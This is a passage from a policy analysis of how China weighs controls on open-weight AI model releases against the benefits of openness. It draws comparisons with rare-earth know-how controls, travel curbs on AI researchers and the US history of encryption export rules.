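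800,000 × 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $5 = $20,000

A developer can train a copy of a model directly on its answers, but the copy is usually weaker than the original. It learns only what the answers reveal, and the developer needs a fairly good model to start from. The original's provider can hide the model's intermediate reasoning, limit how much each customer may ask and close suspicious accounts, but it can't hide the answers without ending the service. Processing know-how is harder to copy from a finished product. A chemist can find out what a magnet is made of, but the magnet reveals much less about how the factory made it.

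An API-only policy in China would slow the spread of a model's abilities but not stop it. Chinese companies would also have to run the model on their own scarce chips, whereas users of a published model provide the chips themselves.

### Watching the experts

Much of the know-how is in experts' heads, so the Chinese government tracks the experts. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that MOFCOM had asked rare-earth companies for lists of their technical experts. The suspected purpose was to prevent leaks abroad, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Tightens Rare Earth Controls... Collecting Even Technicians' Personal Information*. TrendForce's *China's New Rare Earth Rules Reportedly Target Experts, Curb Overseas Travel*, based on the same story, adds that companies had to collect the experts' passports.

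China's limits on AI researchers' travel began as advice. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang had warned leading AI figures against visiting the United States. The officials feared that the travellers might reveal how far Chinese AI had progressed, or that the US might detain them as a bargaining chip. Informal travel restrictions followed, starting at DeepSeek in early 2026 and then spreading to other private AI companies. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says employers were asking top researchers to hand over their passports.

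By May 2026, some AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Previously, some engineers had to report their trips but didn't always need permission (heise online, *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*).

China has long held the passports of academics and executives at state-owned companies, but extending the practice to private AI firms was new. It isn't clear whether seniority or type of work determines who is affected. Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) suggests that such measures could make it harder for Chinese companies to attract and keep good researchers, which would weaken the industry the government wants to protect.

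Travel limits make sense for training know-how, since a researcher who moves to California takes years of experience along. They do little to protect weights, because an engineer with access to the file could send it abroad from an office in Hangzhou. To prevent that, a company needs ordinary computer security that restricts access to a few people and limits how much data may leave the servers. A transfer of several terabytes is large enough to notice.

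### Prosecutions and informers

The best-known leak case in rare earths involved information about reserves, not processing. A court in Nanchang jailed a rare-earth company's deputy manager, surnamed Cheng, for eleven and a half years and a metals company employee, surnamed Ye, for eleven, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese spy agency says foreign agents targeting rare earth and food technology*. Ye had bribed Cheng for seven classified items, including the types, quantities and prices of China's rare-earth reserves, according to Global Times' *Chinese state security authorities warn of industrial chain risks* (2026). In *Foreign agents targeting China's rare earths sector, spy agency claims*, the consultancy Adamas Intelligence nevertheless took the publicity as a warning to the whole industry to "share nothing".

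The chip industry offers a closer parallel. In April 2026 the state security ministry said that a former engineer at a Chinese semiconductor company, surnamed Zhang, had given core production processes to a foreign organisation. The ministry doesn't seem to have described a similar leak of rare-earth separation methods, perhaps because the controls have worked or because it would rather not publicise a failure.

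Enforcement is easier to measure for goods. The law firm Han Kun, in *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (2026), found 238 published penalty decisions on dual-use items in 2025, up from 99 the year before. Customs fined one company 425,000 yuan, about 30% of the goods' value, for trying to export 6.6 tonnes of magnets without a licence, even though it obtained one afterwards. In May 2025 the government had launched a campaign against mineral smuggling through false labels, hidden cargo and detours via third countries. The rise in penalties may reflect closer inspection and a longer list of controlled goods as much as more smuggling. Some shipments are small enough to send by courier. Li (2025), in *China to get tough on rare metals theft*, reports the state security ministry's claim that foreign agents had worked with Chinese criminals to send rare-earth items out of the country through delivery services.

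In June 2026, an announcement by MOFCOM (2026) gave any organisation or individual the right to report suspected violations involving strategic minerals. Besides smuggling, these violations include the unlawful transfer of controlled technology through jobs, consultancy, training, joint research, exhibitions and gifts, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*. For example, a former colleague could report a retired refinery manager who advises a plant in Malaysia. Tacit knowledge usually spreads through such contact between people, but model weights, which the rules don't cover, can leak without anyone teaching anything.

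### Staff and machines abroad

Chinese officials can also slow a transfer by keeping experienced staff and equipment out of a foreign factory. Phartiyal and Wu report in *Foxconn's recall of more Chinese staff tests Apple's India push* that early in 2025 officials in Beijing informally urged regulators and local authorities to limit the know-how and machinery that companies sent to India and Southeast Asia. Inc42's *Foxconn Recalls Chinese Engineers From Indian iPhone Plants* reports that in April the authorities refused to let one of Apple's suppliers send machinery to India for trial production of the iPhone 17.

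Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles many of Apple's phones, later recalled about 300 Chinese engineers from a component factory in southern India. South China Morning Post's *Apple's India push tested as Foxconn recalls 300 Chinese staff* describes it as the second such recall in a few months. It isn't clear that Beijing ordered it. Foxconn began flying in Taiwanese engineers as replacements, and that August Bloomberg reported that Apple would make every iPhone 17 model in India from the start. The recall caused trouble, but Foxconn had other people who knew the work. A company that relied only on Chinese engineers would have a harder time.

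Restricting equipment exports may give China more leverage than restricting know-how. In 2026, Indian electronics manufacturers were again asking Chinese suppliers how new rules would affect shipments of factory machinery, according to NDTV's *China's new export curbs threaten India electronics manufacturing, global supply chain*. China has no such leverage over a foreign company that runs a Chinese model, because the best chips for running it are American designs made mostly in Taiwan.

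With AI companies, Chinese officials have concentrated on teams that move abroad. They kept two Manus executives in China while reviewing the company's sale to Meta, heise online reports. They also investigated whether other start-ups that had left the country had broken export control laws by moving, according to The Straits Times. This is how a government would protect know-how, and it makes sense for a company like Manus, whose value lay largely in its engineers.

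### Is publication an export?

Chinese law defines a technology export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment or cooperation. Publishing model weights for anyone to download free isn't obviously any of these, although the regulations also mention "other means" of transfer. The October draft implies that publication counts as an export, since publication wouldn't otherwise need an automatic licence. DeepSeek and MiniMax seem to have accepted this, since both registered their open releases (also reported in *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026).

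The United States tried a similar rule for encryption software, which keeps messages secret and was then controlled as an arms export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. At the end of that year it issued new rules that counted posting encryption software online as an export unless the publisher took steps to block foreign downloads.

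The new rules didn't cover printed code. PGP's supporters published the source code as books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the pages back into a computer. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the restrictions violated the free speech of the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government relaxed the rules to let anyone publish encryption source code after emailing officials a copy or the web address. In 2021 it dropped the email requirement, except for unusual kinds of encryption.

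The law can treat publication as an export, but the United States couldn't make that rule work for encryption. After 2000, it let people publish encryption code freely as long as they notified the government, which is close to China's proposed automatic licence. China is better placed to enforce a stricter rule, partly because its AI companies can't count on a court to strike it down on free-speech grounds. Leading AI models are also harder to recreate, since building a rival takes thousands of chips, whereas foreign programmers could write their own encryption on a home computer. Foreigners therefore couldn't easily recreate a Chinese model that was never published, but once its developers published it, the control would be as useless as the one on PGP.

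American officials have since avoided this problem with AI by not restricting published models. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, notes that existing US controls on AI software are narrow and apply only to closed-weight models, and argues that many broader controls would be ineffective. The most ambitious attempt, a January 2025 rule, would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best published one, since withholding a model achieves little when people can already download a better one. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

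The American rule would have let a company publish its model without telling anyone first, but the Chinese draft would require it to file before the release, when officials could still stop it.

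## What reasons does Beijing have to allow or stop open releases?

Chinese officials have let companies keep publishing the weights of their best models, even while discussing ways to stop them. Observers offer four explanations. Some think openness is settled policy. Some think Beijing will stop open releases once models are valuable enough, and others think it will do so once they are dangerous enough. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke thinks Beijing is preparing a power that it doesn't need to use yet. Each explanation fits part of the record, but they lead to different predictions about whether Beijing will allow the release of the next very strong Chinese model's weights.

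### Openness as policy

The main evidence that openness is settled policy is President Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the day before the speech and published the weights ten days after it (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*).

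China gains a lot from foreign use of its models. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, sees a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning Chinese models and the technology around them. Other developers have built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme built one of its own models on it. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

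Open releases also help China cope with its shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. If a Chinese company publishes its weights, developers abroad can improve the model on their own machines. Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to run it, which helps them compete with Nvidia. Chinese banks, ministries and military units can run it offline on confidential data, without depending on a supplier who could cut them off. A company could give these institutions the weights privately, but the other benefits depend on publication.

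The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is part of the same effort to win users. In July, 29 countries signed up as founding members. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to offer developing countries finance. WAICO mainly offers access to models. The October draft promises members easier terms, but these would matter mostly for technology that companies supply privately, because published weights would get an automatic licence whoever downloads them.

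Xi seems to have promised less on openness than headlines suggested, so letting companies publish even a world-leading model may not be settled policy, although the best model would attract the most users. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an article in The Strategist, an Australian think tank's publication, traces Xi's slogan, "open source and openness", to a 2017 government plan. State media have applied it to cloud computing, data sets and, in March 2026, chip architecture, so Beijing could honour it for years without publishing a frontier model. The conference chair's statement also asked governments to respect companies' "independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property.

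In the next part of the speech, Xi called for early-warning systems and measures to "prevent abuses and malicious use". Nine days earlier he had told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026). Schaefer thinks the support for open source is real but still expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

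### Keeping what is valuable

Jamison (2026) argues in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* that a country that leads in a technology can either restrict access to it or spread it so widely that others come to depend on it. In July, Jamison thought China was choosing restriction and "jealously guarding its best technologies". Hsu wrote in an essay published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that China's generosity with free models "was always temporary".

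The talks between officials and companies that summer support this view. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, which summarises a Financial Times report, MOFCOM was asking how to keep the West from acquiring China's advanced technology and best start-ups. It discussed limits on downloading weights and on sending key training data abroad. Foreign customers would have kept online access, much as they can still buy Chinese magnets and batteries. The think tank FDD (2026) adds that officials wanted harsher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. Such penalties would protect a company's investment, whether or not they improved public safety.

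Chinese commentators describe the change in similar terms. Analysts told Global Times that China used to depend on imported technology but now exports it too, so it has to keep core technologies from leaving the country. Tan (2026) writes in *China wants the world to use its AI* that, after four decades of learning from others, China must choose how much of its own knowledge to share.

On this view, officials will stop a release when the model is better than anything foreigners can get elsewhere. They will have little reason to stop one that trails American models, and they will allow API access because it earns money without giving away the weights.

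The October draft is the best evidence against this argument. In July, officials discussed stopping foreign downloads, but the draft instead proposes an automatic licence for publication. Jamison and Hsu, who both wrote before it appeared, could answer that China still trails in overall capability and so has nothing to withhold yet. But China already leads in open-weight models, and it lets companies give those models away. The comparison with minerals may fail here because China profits from its cathode methods by keeping them scarce, whereas an open-weight model brings influence only if many people use it.

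### When a model is too dangerous

Anthropic changed this debate in April 2026 when it announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own and had already found old ones in widely used software, including the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as open models approach such abilities, China may make "the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

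Beijing has a security reason to restrict open releases whether or not China leads in AI. A criminal could use a published Chinese model against Chinese banks as easily as against American ones, and Beijing could not recall it. AsiaOne reports that Mythos worried Beijing, although it also led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models get closer to the frontier. It adds that officials lack reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities and may misjudge which models to restrict.

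Some Chinese researchers want to restrict open releases according to how dangerous the model is. Huang Li, whose work Cheung and Wang describe, proposes a list of models that developers may not publish. The list would include any model that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose published parameters could help someone find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, the second condition would cover most models that are good at programming.

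In his Shanghai speech, Xi called for efforts to "forestall loss of control" over AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to DigiChina, knows of no earlier speech in which Xi applied that phrase specifically to AI. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, notes that Chinese leaders treated the safety of basic models as a distant problem while those models lagged, and now give it more attention. But Arcesati finds it unclear whether the talk of export controls comes from fear of unsafe AI or fear of leaking know-how. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary of the speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps the sentences on open source and human control but omits the one on loss of control. Because it omits many other sentences too, this is at most weak evidence about Beijing's priorities.

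If Beijing decides based on how dangerous a model is, officials will test models before release and stop a dangerous one even if it ranks well below its American rivals. They will probably also want safeguards on API access, since an attacker can use a model online too.

The draft's main tests measure size, computing and rank, and its automatic licence would let a company publish a model without showing that it is safe. Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster, even argues that openness helps safety. It says that testing a model costs far less than training one, so researchers everywhere can look for problems in published weights and build tools to deal with them. Researchers can find problems this way, but people who hold copies don't have to install the repairs.

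Moonshot's latest release is even harder to explain on this view. Beijing let the company publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5, a later version of Mythos, in some British tests of cyberattack ability. Chinese officials may not have had comparable test results, and the interim rules included no formal step at which they could refuse. They may also have judged the danger tolerable. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to threaten China with such a model, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models.

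### A switch for later use

Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times that China spent nearly two years "getting the world hooked" on its open models, and thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut them off. The mere possibility of losing the next model gives Beijing some influence over the companies that depend on them, while letting it keep the benefits of openness.

Yuyuan Tantian comes close to confirming this from the Chinese side. It says the revision is meant less to control a few technologies than to build the state's ability to manage technology trade precisely, so that officials can identify and stop transfers that threaten national security. It also explains that interim registration lets officials learn in advance what companies want to export. A government that planned to approve every export would have less use for this information.

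On this reading, officials will approve nearly all releases in ordinary times and change the terms when they need to. They might delay licences during a trade dispute, much as China tightened and then suspended its mineral controls. They would have reason to keep the thresholds in the final catalogue even if they never refused an application.

However, Beijing may not need a new mechanism to stop open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the government could already stop Chinese companies from releasing weights "whether through legal or other means". It kept AI researchers from travelling without a catalogue entry. A catalogue entry for model weights would give officials notice before each release and a public rule to cite, which would make a refusal easier to defend abroad.

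A bigger weakness is that the theory fits almost any outcome, because it can explain allowing every release as keeping the power to stop releases in reserve, and stopping one as using that power. Testing the theory requires predicting when officials would use it. The most obvious occasion is a trade dispute, since none of the other readings gives officials a reason to stop a release over one.

### Webster's undecided balance

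Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks Beijing "has not yet decided precisely how it will strike a balance" between openness and control. Xi's speech fits what he has said since 2014, that development and security each require the other. China's rules on generative AI give the two equal weight. The government insists on both, though it knows they can conflict.

Webster expects officials to curb open releases only when risks that they can't reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. He doubts that fear of dissent, a reason outsiders often suggest, will lead them to do so. Chinese internet users have to verify their identity, platforms monitor them, and running a top model at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware.

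Cyberattacks are a more likely trigger for restrictions, but attackers might need more than a strong model. Anthropic had expert staff and a lot of computing power as well as Mythos when it found its list of flaws. A new Chinese release would change the threat only if it helped attackers who had the skills and motive to attack China but lacked a good enough model. This argument will weaken as models do more of the experts' work. The risk of biological weapons could also persuade Beijing to restrict releases, particularly after an alarming demonstration. But instead of stopping releases, officials could require developers to remove dangerous material from training data or train models to refuse certain requests. Users can weaken these safeguards by training an open model further, but officials might still consider them sufficient.

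China also gains time by being behind. American companies will probably encounter any new kind of danger first, so Beijing can watch what happens before deciding whether to allow the open release of a Chinese model that reaches the same level some months later. A serious incident might therefore lead it to stop open releases of the most advanced models while still allowing others.

Webster wrote in August, before the draft, but little in the draft contradicts him. An undecided government would want advance notice and a licence whose terms it can change, and the draft provides both. Thorbecke and Webster therefore agree on much of what Beijing is doing, though Thorbecke stresses the message to foreigners and Webster stresses that the leadership hasn't made up its mind. Webster also warns against treating Beijing's tolerance as a puzzle, because that assumes there was good reason to expect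 a ban.

### What Washington did first

Beijing could copy or respond to two American measures. The first was the AI diffusion rule, a short-lived Biden administration rule of January 2025 that controlled the weights of closed models, with exceptions for close allies. It also covered closed models that foreign companies developed with American chips, according to *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (Du, 2025). The rule exempted published weights because officials thought their economic and social benefits outweighed the threat.

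MOFCOM objected at the time that the American rule obstructed normal trade and harmed global innovation. Its own draft now uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and also treats published weights less strictly than private ones. Yuyuan Tantian says the two differ because Washington sorted countries by how much it trusted them, while China relies on objective technical measures. This is mostly fair, although China also sorts countries by offering WAICO members easier terms.

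The second measure was the order of 12 June 2026 that took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says the models were offline for 18 days. MOFCOM was meeting Chinese companies that month, and the order could have influenced those talks, but the dates alone don't prove it. *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* (Hsiao, 2026) says that limits on Chinese models would mirror Washington's and show that both governments saw such models as strategic assets.

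It could also have taught Beijing the opposite lesson, that China gains most by staying open while Washington restricts. R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, argues that the order helped Chinese developers of open models and showed foreign customers that Washington could switch off American AI. Z.ai released a large open model a day after Anthropic cut off access abroad. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, accepts that a Mythos-class model could justify export controls, but says that three years of chip controls did not secure a lasting American lead. It reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026.

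That gain would shrink if foreign governments kept Chinese models out. Cheung and Wang report that by July some people in Washington were discussing a ban on open-weight models from certain countries. Another Lawfare article compares the models to the cheap telecoms equipment that China once supplied to countries such as Ethiopia. Ethiopia then needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to recover some bargaining power. Companies can change models much faster than a country can change its phone network, so Beijing has less to gain from such dependence than it had in telecoms.

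### What companies want

Public accounts of the 2026 consultation describe officials' questions in more detail than companies' answers. According to TechRepublic, officials asked whether to bar foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from producing advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance. A ban would have cut Chinese companies off from the best factories. The October draft instead offers an automatic licence for sending such designs abroad. Both the chip and weights proposals became much milder between July and October, which fits Yuyuan Tantian's report that officials adopted many of the companies' suggestions. Stan quotes Yuyuan Tantian's assurance that AI companies can continue their commercial work "as usual".

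The companies don't all want to publish, though. Z.ai kept its main model closed in 2024 and switched to open releases after DeepSeek's success with R1. Li Zixuan, a director at the company, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that open models bring fame, which brings paying customers: "You need to expand the cake first". Li also said that Americans don't trust a Chinese company's API, so Z.ai has to publish its models to reach them at all.

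Other companies have more to gain from closing their models. Training costs rise with each generation, and anyone can offer a published model at a lower price than its developer. In an April column, Thorbecke (2026) described Alibaba's retreat from openness as a way to cover costs and escape a price war. Alibaba owns a large cloud business, so it can offer its models to customers itself and sell them other services. ByteDance has published some models but keeps its best-known ones closed. Moonshot technicians told The Strategist in May that the research team favoured openness and the marketing team wanted the revenue of a closed model.

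Alibaba has gone back and forth on open releases. It offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API and kept Qwen 3.7 closed, then announced two days after Xi's speech that Qwen 3.8 would be open. The Strategist calls the speech the likely reason. Webster notes that Alibaba, like Moonshot, now seeks a share of the revenue from other companies that host its model, which gives it a commercial reason to release the model openly. If such agreements bring in enough money, companies will feel less pressure to close their models.

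Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in the Communist Party's main newspaper in 2025 that the industry should treat open and closed models as "two legs", one for developing the industry and the other for protecting national security. An executive can cite this to justify either choice, so a closed model from one company is poor evidence of a government order. If several companies with different finances closed their best models within a few weeks, an order or private pressure would be a better explanation.

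### Where the readings part

Most of what has happened so far fits more than one reading, because no Chinese model has clearly led the world and no known disaster has involved one. The table shows what each reading implies in three cases that would distinguish them. Each case changes only one thing.

| What happens | If openness is policy | If China withholds what is valuable | If danger decides | If Beijing is keeping a switch in reserve |
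|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model leads the world, and tests find no unusual danger | Officials allow publication | Officials stop it | Officials allow it | Officials allow it, but point out that they could stop it |
| A Chinese model trails overall but is extremely good at cyberattacks | Officials allow it, perhaps with safeguards | Officials allow it | Officials stop it | Officials probably allow it |
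| A dispute with the United States worsens, with no change in the models | No change | No change | No change | Officials delay or refuse licences |

Kimi K3.1 Pro came closest to the second case. Its release is some evidence against the idea that Beijing decides based on how dangerous a model is, though the model may not have been dangerous enough to worry Beijing. The release is not evidence against the idea that Beijing would withhold a leading model, because American models were ahead.

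The way officials stopped a release would also suggest their motive. If they kept a model from foreigners but let any Chinese company have the file, they would probably be protecting an advantage. Officials who feared misuse would limit copies inside China too, because a thief or a careless employee could leak one. Rules on API access are a similar clue. The American order of June stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models even online, which makes sense if the worry is misuse. China's draft does not restrict online use of restricted models, which is easier to explain by a wish to keep the technology than by a fear of its users.

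The final catalogue may provide evidence sooner than any of these cases. If the ministries keep the automatic licence and must grant it to any company that files correctly, they will have somewhat limited their own power to stop releases, as supporters of openness would expect. If they add a safety test, concern about danger will be a more plausible motive. A vague licence that officials can delay without giving a reason would suit a government that wants to allow or stop releases at will, or one that still hasn't decided.
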